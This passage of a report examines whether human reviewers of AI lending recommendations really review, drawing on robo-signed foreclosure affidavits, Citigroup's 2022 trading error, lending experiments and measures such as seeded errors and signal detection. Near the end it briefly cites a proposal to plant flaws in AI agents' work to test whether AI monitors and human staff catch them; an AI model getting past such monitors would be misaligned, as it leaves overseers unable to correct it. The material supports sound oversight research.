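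The problem is worse in lending because officers rarely hear about wrongful refusals. Each time they skip reading a file and no trouble follows, reading it seems to have been unnecessary.

### Three minutes for a twelve-minute file

Suppose Norbury starts taking applications through a price-comparison website, and its scoring model, system B, makes 1,200 recommendations a day instead of about 1,000 a month. The bank increases its loan officers from six to ten, and each has six hours a day for reviews. Together they have 3,600 minutes a day, or 3 minutes per case.

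If reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, the officers can read 300 files a day, a quarter of the total, and must sign the other 900 unread. Norbury would need 40 officers to read them all.

If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, the model makes 24 errors a day. Officers who pick their 300 files at random will see about six of them, so about 18 will usually get through even if the officers catch every error in the files they read. If they instead focus on scores close to the bank's cut-off, where the decision seems hardest, they will catch more of the borderline mistakes. But a faulty income figure that pushed a score from 3% to 20% would look like an easy refusal, so they wouldn't open the file.

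Officers could also spend three minutes on every application. That is enough time to compare an income figure with a tax return if the screen shows them side by side, but not to find the tax return, read six months of bank statements and ring the applicant.

An officer who follows the model under these conditions may not be biased at all. With three minutes and no other information, agreeing with a model that is right 98% of the time is sensible, and training on automation bias won't give him more time. Time pressure may also make errors worse when the bias does occur. In the tumour experiment, it left the frequency of automation bias at about 7% but appeared to make the resulting errors larger, although the numbers were too small for more than a descriptive comparison.

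### Checking a model against its own data

More time helps only if the reviewer has information beyond the model's data to check its output against. Officers who see only the data the model used tend to repeat its mistakes, as in the electrician's case. Their agreement adds no independent evidence, although it looks like a second opinion in the records.

An explanation from the model doesn't necessarily stop human review from becoming a formality. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations can increase people's over-reliance on AI. They reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. For a refusal based on low income, that might mean having the applicant's payslip to hand.

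Reviewers may therefore add most when they have information that isn't in the model's data. For example, an applicant may have told the officer on the phone that she was on maternity leave for half of last year. If the bank's procedure forbids him to use such information, or gives him nowhere to record it, he can do little more than reread the same data.

### Disagreeing costs more than agreeing

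At many firms, reviewers must justify overriding the AI but not agreeing with it. Suppose an override at Norbury takes 15 minutes because the officer has to write a note and get a supervisor's approval. At three minutes a case, the officer could have reviewed five other files in that time.

Agreeing with the model is also safer for the reviewer, whatever it does to the applicant. If he overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the file contains his name and his reasons. If he confirms a refusal that was wrong, probably nobody will ever know. If he confirms an approval and the borrower defaults, he can say that the model made the same mistake.

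Even a little extra effort seems to discourage people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The participants had no career at stake, so the effect could well be stronger on employees.

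If a bank asks officers for a note when they override the AI but for nothing when they agree with it, agreeing is easier, even for an officer who has doubts. Banks have good reasons to ask for the note, since an unexplained override may hide favouritism or discrimination.

### Reviewing only the high scores, or only the low ones

People who are short of time ration their attention, and a score makes this easy. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, found this in 2026 when it looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose which candidates to take forward.

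The regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Managers concentrated on the high scorers. They approved the lower scores without real thought or did nothing, so a low score was in effect final.

In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked on each of them. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

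A lender does the same thing when it reviews only approvals and lets all the model's refusals stand. It has an obvious motive, because a bad loan costs it money, whereas wrongly refusing the electrician costs it only the profit it would have made on the loan.

Reviewing only refusals has the same defect, though it seems kinder to applicants. The electrician's bank has officers confirm declines and sends most approvals out automatically. If its accounting feed recorded a one-off insurance payout as regular income, the model might give a 3% risk to someone whose real risk was 9%. She would get a loan she couldn't afford, and no officer would have read her file. Her missed payments would eventually reveal the mistake, which doesn't happen after a wrongful refusal. That is a reason to favour reviewing refusals if the bank can review only one group, but it still couldn't truthfully tell its borrowers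 that a person had checked their loans.

### The foreclosure affidavits of 2010

Two well-documented financial cases show how these mechanisms combine. Neither involved AI, so a model that nobody understood can't be the explanation for either.

In 23 American states and other jurisdictions, a mortgage company had to go to court before it could foreclose, that is, take a borrower's home because she had stopped paying. In many of these cases, an employee swore in an affidavit that they personally knew the borrower was behind on payments and how much she owed. Courts routinely decided such cases without a trial, so it mattered a great deal whether the employee had checked these facts.

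Jeffrey Stephan led a team at the mortgage company GMAC. In a June 2010 deposition (Maine District Court, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, 2010), he estimated that he received 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month to sign, or about 400 a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. He compared the main figures with the company's computer system and looked at the borrower's name, but he didn't read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached. He relied on the outside lawyers who drafted the affidavits to get them right.

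Other companies did much the same. The inspector general of the US housing department (HUD OIG) investigated how five companies, including GMAC's owner, Ally Financial, had foreclosed on government-insured loans. HUD OIG's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) reports that some of the bank's employees admitted signing up to 600 documents a day. The bank had given some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation" only so that they could sign.

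The signers told senior managers that they couldn't handle the workload, but in March 2008 management cut the time for processing affidavits from between five and seven days to one or two. Staff were asked by email to sign each morning's documents by noon and encouraged to set aside 30 minutes for it. A signer with 100 affidavits would have had 18 seconds for each in that half-hour.

One manager at Wells Fargo then tried to show how many people the job needed. For two weeks, she and her staff would read and verify every affidavit before signing it. A backlog built up within days, and her superiors told her to go back to signing without reading.

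HUD OIG's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) reports that many signers believed someone had already verified the figures, but none of them could describe the process effectively. Quality-control staff testified that they concentrated on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible. The bank also judged employees partly on volume, and performance reviews quoted in National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans* show that employees were expected to handle as many as 50 documents an hour. In ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, a Chase employee claimed only "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

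Lack of time and bad incentives are the clearest causes here, although the incentive wasn't always money. Stephan testified that his pay didn't depend on volume and that he was following company policy. Misplaced trust also contributed, since each person assumed someone earlier in the process had done the checking.

The case also illustrates how rare errors and missing information can together turn review into a formality. Examiners looked at about 2,800 files from 14 companies for the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the OTS, which then supervised savings banks. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and only a limited number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead. A signer who read nothing would therefore usually have sworn to a real default.

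The exceptions included borrowers who had filed for bankruptcy shortly beforehand, had legal protection as members of the armed forces, or were keeping to a trial agreement for lower payments. In such cases, checking the debt against the company's records, as Stephan did, could confirm the amount without showing that the foreclosure had to stop. The examiners cautioned that they had seen too few files to estimate how many foreclosures were wrongful.

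In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a proposed $25 billion settlement with the five companies, according to HUD OIG's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012).

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In Citigroup's trading error of May 2022, the system did warn the trader that something was wrong. The trader meant to enter 58 million as the dollar value of a basket of shares but typed it into the field for the number of units, which created a $444 billion order spread over 349 stocks.

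One figure on the screen made the mistake look correct. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a data feed was unavailable that morning, so the software used a unit price of minus one. It multiplied this by 58 million and displayed a value of minus 58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million for a sale and carried on. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

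A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) states that 65 were hard blocks, which no trader could override, and the rest were soft warnings. The warning that should have given the basket's total value showed only a message that market data were missing. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through the list. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

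Colleagues who monitored trading didn't catch the error either. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. The error cost Citigroup $48 million.

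The trader had a number in mind and stopped checking when it appeared in the value field, which is close to anchoring. The list of warnings shows how a review step can overwhelm the person using it. People may also learn to dismiss alerts that seldom matter, but the regulators' findings are narrower. The PRA concluded that traders could click through the pop-ups "with ease", and the FCA criticised the firm for not reviewing the design.

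Despite 711 warnings, the trader found the error only after opening a separate risk system, eleven minutes after placing the order. The trader expected a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion, but the system showed minus $800 million, and the figure was growing fast. The system revealed the error because it calculated the firm's position from the trades themselves, independently of the faulty value on the order screen.

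### Does the reviewer exist to take the blame?

One possible reason firms keep reviewers who have so little chance of catching errors is that the reviewers can take the blame when the system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that this person may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

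Human review can become a formality without anyone planning it. Each of Norbury's ten officers signs 120 recommendations a day. If a newspaper reports a wrongful refusal, the bank can identify the officer who signed it much more easily than it can explain why it employs ten officers instead of 40.

The two financial cases support Elish only in part. Stephan became the best-known figure in the foreclosure scandal, although he testified that he had followed company policy. But the companies paid for the settlement, and in the Citigroup case the regulators fined the firm and criticised its controls at length. Blame may shift back to the organisation when an authority investigates thoroughly. A single refused loan rarely gets such an investigation, so Elish's argument may fit everyday lending better than a public scandal.

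The main reply is that a named person has a reason to look. A law firm writing on Mondaq argues that employees step in when they feel ownership, and that they feel less of it when AI makes decisions out of sight or responsibility is spread across departments. This is professional opinion, but some experimental evidence supports it. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that participants in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other aspects of the task didn't have the same benefit.

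The foreclosure affidavits suggest that naming a responsible person isn't enough to make review real. Each signer put his own name to a sworn statement, yet most didn't read what they signed. They were formally responsible for the truth of the affidavits, but at Wells Fargo their managers held them to a noon deadline. Naming a reviewer therefore seems likely to help only if his managers judge him on accuracy and give him the time and documents he needs. Otherwise, it would make more sense to name the manager who set the workload.

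## What have experiments found about people reviewing credit decisions made with models?

Researchers have mostly compared a person deciding alone, a model deciding alone, and a person deciding after seeing the model's recommendation. People can decide better with a model than without one and still do worse than the model alone. For human oversight, the important comparison is with the model alone, because a bank adds a reviewer to catch the model's mistakes.

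### Professionals who saw only the AI's data

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who worked in banking or human resources. The 705 bankers chose between loan applicants, and the others chose between job applicants.

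In February 2023, 528 members of the public, acting as loan applicants, decided how much they would repay if a banker lent them 100 points, worth €4.30. The loan would grow to 300 points, and they could repay any amount from nothing to all 300. On average they chose to repay 108. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would repay most. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

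That summer, each banker saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Some bankers had no AI, some saw grades from the fair model, and some saw grades from the generic model, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Every banker's pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants repaid.

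The participants made little use of the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant far above the other, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The applicants whom the bankers chose repaid 109 points on average without AI, 110 with the generic model and 107 with the fair one. If the bankers had followed the models, they would have received 120 points with the generic model and 115 with the fair one. These last two figures may overstate how well the models perform, because the models had learned from the same 528 people and the researchers didn't test them on a separate group.

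Participants ignored most of the advice, but its bias still affected applicants. For example, if a model prefers the man in each of 1,000 pairs of a man and a woman, people who follow it 55% of the time will pick 450 women, compared with about 500 if they choose at random. In the experiment, participants who saw the generic model's grades chose Italians less often than participants without AI. Participants were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one.

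The effect on women is less clear because Gaudeul and colleagues describe it in two ways. Participants without AI favoured women overall, although the bankers among them showed no preference. In the summary, Gaudeul and colleagues write that the generic model turned this overall preference into a bias against women, but in one part of the results chapter they write only that it reduced the bias against men. In both descriptions, the model moved choices towards men.

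Participants also had their own biases. With the fair model, the overall preference for women disappeared, but German participants still favoured Germans. The applicant preferences that participants stated before the task affected their choices about equally with either model or no model. In later interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model.

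Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. Unlike an officer who signs two hundred declines unread, these participants had no queue, and disagreeing took no more effort than agreeing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well people judge when they are free to disagree than of how often bank employees disagree. The repayments also measured generosity rather than the ability to repay a loan.

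An earlier experiment found something similar with laypeople. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen paid online workers to estimate the chance that borrowers on a peer-to-peer lending site would default. Workers who saw a model's estimate predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the model alone. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the model's, so they couldn't rely on the model more when it was more accurate. The bankers in the later European experiment also did worse than their models, so inexperience probably isn't the whole explanation.

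The pattern extends beyond lending. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was people, and to fall short when it was the AI. The experiments used older AI systems and came from many fields, so the average is weak evidence about any particular bank.

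### How good an override has to be

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still improve on its decisions by knowing when to override them. Suppose a model is right about 90 applications in 100. An officer who overrides ten of them at random will, on average, correct one mistake and make nine new ones, which raises the number of mistakes from 10 to 18. If seven of the ten overrides are right, the number falls to 6.

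If both kinds of mistake cost the same, an override helps on average only when the model is more likely to be wrong than right about that applicant. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the odds are nine to one that it is right before the loan officer looks at the file. To justify an override, the officer needs evidence that is more than nine times as likely to appear when the model is wrong as when it is right. A tax return that shows four times the recorded income easily meets this standard, but a feeling that the applicant sounded nervous almost certainly doesn't. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the evidence has to be more than 49 times as likely. If one kind of mistake costs more than the other, weaker evidence can justify an override that prevents the more expensive mistake.

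Evidence that strong usually has to come from private information, meaning something relevant that the model doesn't know.

### Lenders who knew their borrowers

The best experimental evidence on private information comes from trade credit, in which suppliers let business customers pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, ran a field experiment with suppliers that used Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit.

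*Machine + Man* (2019), the working version, describes an experiment covering 428 suppliers and close to 500,000 customers. From 30 November 2018, a random half of the suppliers could use an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limits, and were meant to do so if they had private information about a customer. None of them knew they were taking part in an experiment. The other half had no slider, but some could already depart from the recommendation, with or without a manager's approval. The experiment therefore compared more discretion with less, and neither group shows the results of using the model alone.

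Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than suppliers without it. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and didn't lend more in total. Their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores then improved relative to the other group's. All of the improvement in credit risk came from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts, and the slider made no detectable difference for other customers.

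Private information ought to matter most here. A supplier who delivers timber to a small joinery every week can see how busy the workshop is, which isn't in the model's data. Suppliers were also more likely to have written comments about the customers for whom they departed furthest from the model. But the model had the least data on these same firms, so the gains may be due as much to the model's weakness as to what suppliers knew.

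Discretion had a different effect where suppliers competed for the same customer. Suppliers with the slider took on worse credit risks but later received larger orders. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021), which discusses the experiment, also mentions the larger orders. A supplier may knowingly accept more late payment because it earns a margin on the goods it sells, whereas a bank that only lends has no sales margin to compensate for it.

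Costello and colleagues followed the suppliers only until February 2019, so the study could not capture long-term losses. Credit2B didn't save the slider adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts customers owed. The later credit scores, one of the two measures of success, came from Credit2B's own model. Costello also sat on an advisory board for the company.

Two studies of actual loans had similar findings, although neither is an experiment. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit, compared with following the AI's advice, when they used more "soft" information that doesn't fit into a standard form, such as the reason for a lawsuit. They added less where their own interests might conflict with the company's.

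Liu compared loan officers with a machine-learning model on more than 30,000 loans made by a Chinese small-business lender between 2011 and 2015. The model was much better at using the figures on file. The officers were better at getting new information, often by phone, and they used odd figures, such as a jump in cash flow, to decide what to ask about. If that is typical, a bank gains more by letting officers phone applicants than by having them recheck the score.

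### When the model replaces the underwriter or checks the committee

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in American car lending that compared an algorithm with the ordinary human process for underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend and on what terms. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. If the default figure is relative, as the wording suggests, the algorithm had about 93 defaults for every 100 under the human process.

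The underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results became much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. This can be a problem for banks that automate the easy cases and send the difficult ones to a person, as the electrician's bank does with middling scores. Involving an officer in a difficult case makes sense if he can find out something new, but otherwise it may be the kind of case he judges worst.

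The gap was also wider at approval thresholds where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. For example, an underwriter who wants a loan approved might describe the borrower so that the application just meets the limit. The slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite research on loan officers' incentives to manipulate figures in this way. But the experiment compared two ways of making the decision, so it can't show whether the same underwriters would have improved the algorithm's results by reviewing them.

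Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar studied the reverse arrangement, in which a score is used to check people's work. Their working paper *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, first issued in 2013, describes an experiment at a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses, where credit committees relied heavily on soft information from loan officers. The researchers randomly varied whether and when the committees saw a credit score. With the score, committees got through more work and referred fewer cases to managers, and the lending became more profitable.

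Effort and output also rose when committees had to reach a first decision before seeing the score. Members couldn't have used the score in that decision, so Paravisini and Schoar concluded that expecting to see it led them to make better use of what they already knew. These were conventional credit scores, but AI could have the same effect, because an officer who knows that a model's assessment will follow has a reason to make their own carefully.

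### How well private information explains the results

A common reading of these studies is that reviewers' discretion helps when they have information the model lacks and bear the consequences of the decision, and does harm when they only second-guess the same data.

| Study | Did people know things the model didn't? | What did they stand to gain or lose? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | No | Pay depended on repayment | No better than without AI; worse than following it |
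| Green and Chen | No | Pay depended on accuracy | Better than without the model; worse than the model alone |
| Costello and colleagues | Yes, about some customers | Unpaid bills, but also sales | More discretion helped only with firms about which little was public |
| Jansen and colleagues | Possibly | Some interests may have conflicted with the lender's | The algorithm did better, especially on risky and complex loans |
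| Paravisini and Schoar | Yes | Not measured separately | Scores made committees more productive and lending more profitable |

The evidence is stronger for the part about information. People did not improve on the model when they had the same data, and more discretion helped suppliers only with customers whom outsiders knew least about. But no experiment in the table varied the private information. A direct test would be to give a random half of officers phone-call notes that the model hasn't seen, then compare their overrides with the other half's.

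The part about bearing the result is less convincing. In both experiments where participants had no private information, they were paid for good choices but still didn't beat the model, so having something at stake isn't enough. Conflicting interests seem to make discretion less useful, judging by the car loans and Chen and colleagues' small-business loans. But the suppliers bore the results of their decisions and still chose riskier customers, because they also wanted sales. It matters which result a person bears, and nobody in a bank personally bears the consequences of wrongly refusing the electrician.

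By second-guessing the AI, the European bankers lost money compared with following it, but they did about as well as colleagues who worked without it. Encouraging people to question a model may even help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, published as *The Power of Disagreement*. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. The experiment compared two ways of using the AI, so it doesn't establish that either was better than the AI alone.

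### The refused applicants

All comparisons of real lending decisions have the same gap as Norbury's records. Costello and colleagues note that most lending data don't identify the good borrowers a lender rejected.

Comparing default rates among approved loans can make the stricter decision-maker look more skilful. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 100 applicants to its officers and 100 similar ones to a model. The officers approve 50 applicants, of whom two default, a rate of 4%. The model approves 70, of whom four default, a rate of 5.7%. The officers appear to be better judges. But if a repaid loan earns €1,000 and a default costs €6,000, the officers' loans earn €36,000 and the model's earn €42,000. The model also approves 18 more people who repay their loans.

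Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the two sides may still approve different kinds of people even when their applicants are similar. The 6.8% difference in defaults on car loans covers only applicants who got a loan, so it could partly reflect whom each side turned away. The higher profits are reassuring for the lender, but they don't show how many good applicants each side refused.

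The other studies have this problem to different degrees. Green and Chen used loans that investors had already funded, so their data left out anyone who had failed to get one. The suppliers mostly raised or lowered credit limits, which kept most customers in the data, though a customer whose limit fell to zero would drop out. The European experiment avoids the problem because every applicant had decided how much to repay before any banker chose between them. The researchers could therefore score the choices the bankers didn't make, but only because they used a game instead of real loans.

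The gap also distorts how a bank evaluates its own overrides. If managers judge officers by the defaults that follow their overrides, they can detect when an officer was too generous but not when one was too cautious, so refusing is the safest choice for the officer.

A credit bureau's records can fill part of the gap if another lender approves the applicant and she repays. But that loan may have had a different size or interest rate, and someone whom every lender refuses has no repayment record. A bank can also approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. This gives it real outcomes but causes some extra defaults, and the bank has to avoid lending to people who clearly can't afford the loans.

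### Advice with a person's name on it

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with a large European savings bank, comparing investment advice from an AI alone with advice over which a human banker had the final say. Involving the banker didn't make the advice worse, and it made customers more likely to follow the advice, especially for riskier investments.

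Customers in that experiment benefited from following the advice. But further analysis suggested that the banker's involvement made the advice more appealing without convincing customers that it was more accurate. A bank could therefore win customers' trust by adding a reviewer who contributes nothing, so it has a commercial reason to keep nominal oversight.

None of the lending experiments above tested loan officers, underwriters or fraud analysts who review the work of a language model. The reviewers saw scores, grades or recommended limits, so researchers could count how often they departed from them. Norbury's drafting tool produces several pages of fluent text, and its worst mistake might be leaving out a debt. An officer can correct an omission only if he notices it, and it is hard to estimate from the results on credit scores how often he would.

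## How can an organisation measure whether its reviewers are reviewing?

Researchers know which recommendations were wrong, so they can count the errors that reviewers catch. A bank rarely knows this about its own cases, so it tends to rely on what its software already records, such as signatures and times. Those records take almost no effort to collect, but an officer can produce perfect ones without catching a single error. Measuring missed errors takes more work because someone first has to establish the right answer.

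A bank has to test its own officers on its own files rather than rely on a catch rate from published research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, which leaves a gap between research and practice. The examples below use Norbury's scoring model, system B, at its original volume of about 1,000 applications a month.

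### Signatures and minutes

A sign-off record shows that someone used an officer's login to act on a recommendation before it took effect. If the signature is missing, the process has failed. Crowell & Moring, in their account of the OCC's framework, note that approval and intervention records can also help show whether oversight was effective. But a bank can get a signature on every case just by making the field compulsory.

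An organisation can also usefully record what the officer had on the screen. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, suggests auditing decision records for missing fields, such as the evidence or the machine's uncertainty. The officer can't have compared the tax return with the income field if the return never appeared on his screen, though he may not have read it even if it did.

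Time per case can rule out a proper review but can't confirm one. If a file takes 12 minutes to read and officers typically sign after 40 seconds, they aren't reading most files. A long time may only mean that the officer left the file open while doing something else, and a required minimum time would encourage that. Averages can also hide differences between files. An average of three minutes could mean three minutes on every file, or 30 seconds on nine files and 25½ minutes on the tenth.

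### Override rates

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers don't follow. If the bank knows that the model makes mistakes, a rate of zero suggests that reviewers aren't reviewing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the stronger claim that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. Suppose 5% of system B's recommendations are wrong and the officers catch a fifth of them. They would override about ten in every 1,000 recommendations, and the chance of overriding none of 1,000 would be less than one in 20,000.

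An override rate above zero is much harder to interpret than a rate of zero. The rate may rise because officers are catching more errors, because the model has become worse, or because officers have started rejecting sound recommendations. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and officers override 5%, they may have caught every error or overridden only correct recommendations. Setting a target makes the rate even harder to interpret, since officers can meet it by overriding cases in which nobody is likely to complain.

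*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at the quality of overrides and checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change the outcome. Norbury could compare each override with the letter the customer received. If the central credit team reversed a third of the overrides, the officers have less power than the override rate suggests.

### Written reasons

A useful note includes something the bank can check, such as "Feed shows €11,000 for the year, tax return shows €44,000." A note like "Financials reviewed, recommendation appropriate" is less useful. The bank can test a note by attaching it to another applicant's file and seeing whether it still makes sense. If it does, the note provides no evidence that the officer read the original file.

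Norbury could ask someone who doesn't know how the cases turned out to grade a random sample of notes. The grader would check whether each note cites specific evidence, whether that evidence is in the file, and whether it supports the decision. The sample should include cases where the officer agreed with the model, because missed errors are among them.

Judging reviews by their notes still favours officers who write well. Officers can decide first and find reasons later, copy an old note, or have a language model write a new one that cites real figures from the file. So poor notes are fairly good evidence of poor review, but good notes are weaker evidence of careful review.

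### A second decision, made blind

In a blind second review, another officer decides the same case without seeing the model's recommendation or the first officer's decision. This can uncover errors in cases where the first officer accepted the recommendation, which the override log can't do.

Suppose Norbury takes 100 refusals that its officers confirmed, and blind reviewers would have approved 12 of the applicants. Sensible officers sometimes disagree, so the bank didn't necessarily refuse all 12 wrongly. To find out how often they disagree, Norbury can have two blind reviewers assess each file in another set. If the two disagree on 10 files in 100, 12 is close to the ordinary level of disagreement. Someone should still examine the 12 files in full.

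Agreement can also mislead, because two officers who look at the same faulty income figure will probably make the same mistake. Seniority doesn't protect a second reviewer from being swayed by the AI's answer if they can see it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* treats second-level overseers as fallible in the same ways as first-level ones, including through automation bias. The bank also needs to select the files at random, since a manager who picks them can leave out the awkward ones.

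A bank can also ask the same officer to decide before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and the reverse. For Norbury, the worrying cases would be when an officer was going to approve, saw "decline" and wrongly changed his mind.

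This procedure may be better at measuring the problem than fixing it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which requiring physicians to make their own assessment first didn't make their oversight more effective.

### What counts as a wrong recommendation?

To measure how many errors officers catch, Norbury has to define an error. Repayment is hard to use as the standard because the outcome of a five-year loan may not be known for five years, and a refused applicant has no loan to repay. It is also a poor test of a single decision. If the model correctly estimates a 3% chance of default for each of 100 borrowers, about three of them will default, even though lending to them was sound.

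It makes more sense to judge a recommendation by what the bank could have known on the day. Norbury might call a recommendation wrong if the bank's rules, applied to correct and complete evidence, would have produced the opposite one. By that standard, the recommendation to refuse the electrician was wrong, because her real income would have given her a score of 3%. An employee can establish this in an afternoon.

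This definition assumes that the model and the lending rules are sound. If the model overestimates the risk of everyone in a particular trade, correct data will still produce bad recommendations, and officers who accept them will get full marks. To find such errors, Norbury could have a panel of experienced underwriters decide a sample of files without seeing the score. If the panel disagrees on a case, the bank should report it separately instead of forcing an answer. Missed payments in the first few months can later provide some evidence, but only about approved applicants.

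*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) points out that unfair recommendations need their own standard. For example, Norbury could test officers with pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's nationality. This would show whether officers notice unequal treatment of otherwise identical people, but not whether they notice a rule that treats everyone alike yet excludes far more people from one group.

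### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a case with a deliberately wrong recommendation that the bank places among ordinary cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Because the bank created the error, it can tell whether a reviewer was right without waiting for the outcome of the case.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a way to test AI judgement in science that also suits this purpose. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and then introduces one known change. Norbury could take a closed file that two underwriters have checked, replace the applicant's yearly income with a single quarter's, and run the model again. If the recommendation changes from "approve" to "decline", the tester knows it is wrong because the altered income caused the change. Because the file contains only one error, the officer's note also shows whether he found it or overrode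 the model for an unrelated reason.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for companies that develop AI. Testers would plant flaws in the work of AI agents and calculate the share that neither AI monitors nor human staff caught. According to the paper, nobody has publicly reported such a test of the human reviewers downstream of those monitors.

The test has to include sound recommendations as well as seeded errors, because an officer who overrides everything catches every error. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people on only one of the two kinds of item.

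### Telling skill from willingness

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they report one of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply it to people who look for errors in AI output.

Applied to a loan department, the theory is that each file leaves the officer with some degree of suspicion that the recommendation is wrong. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some look innocent and some correct ones look odd. The officer overrides the recommendation when his suspicion passes a certain level.

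Two rates describe what he does:

- H, the hit rate, is the share of wrong recommendations that he overrides.
- F, the false override rate, is the share of right recommendations that he overrides.

Two further numbers follow from them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2%) is about −2. Sensitivity, d′, is how much more suspicious the officer is, on average, of wrong recommendations than of right ones. If it is zero, he overrides both equally often and his review is no better than chance. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which he overrides. It is zero when he is neutral and positive when he is reluctant to override.

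Suppose Norbury's officers override 30 of 200 seeded errors and 16 of 800 sound recommendations. Then H is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%, and F is 2%. The formulas give a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 1.5. The officers can tell wrong recommendations from sound ones to some extent, but they accept nearly all the recommendations they review.

The results are much less precise for individuals. If each of six officers gets about 33 seeded errors and one of them catches five, the 95% interval for his hit rate runs from about 7% to 31%. Norbury shouldn't rank its officers on such figures.

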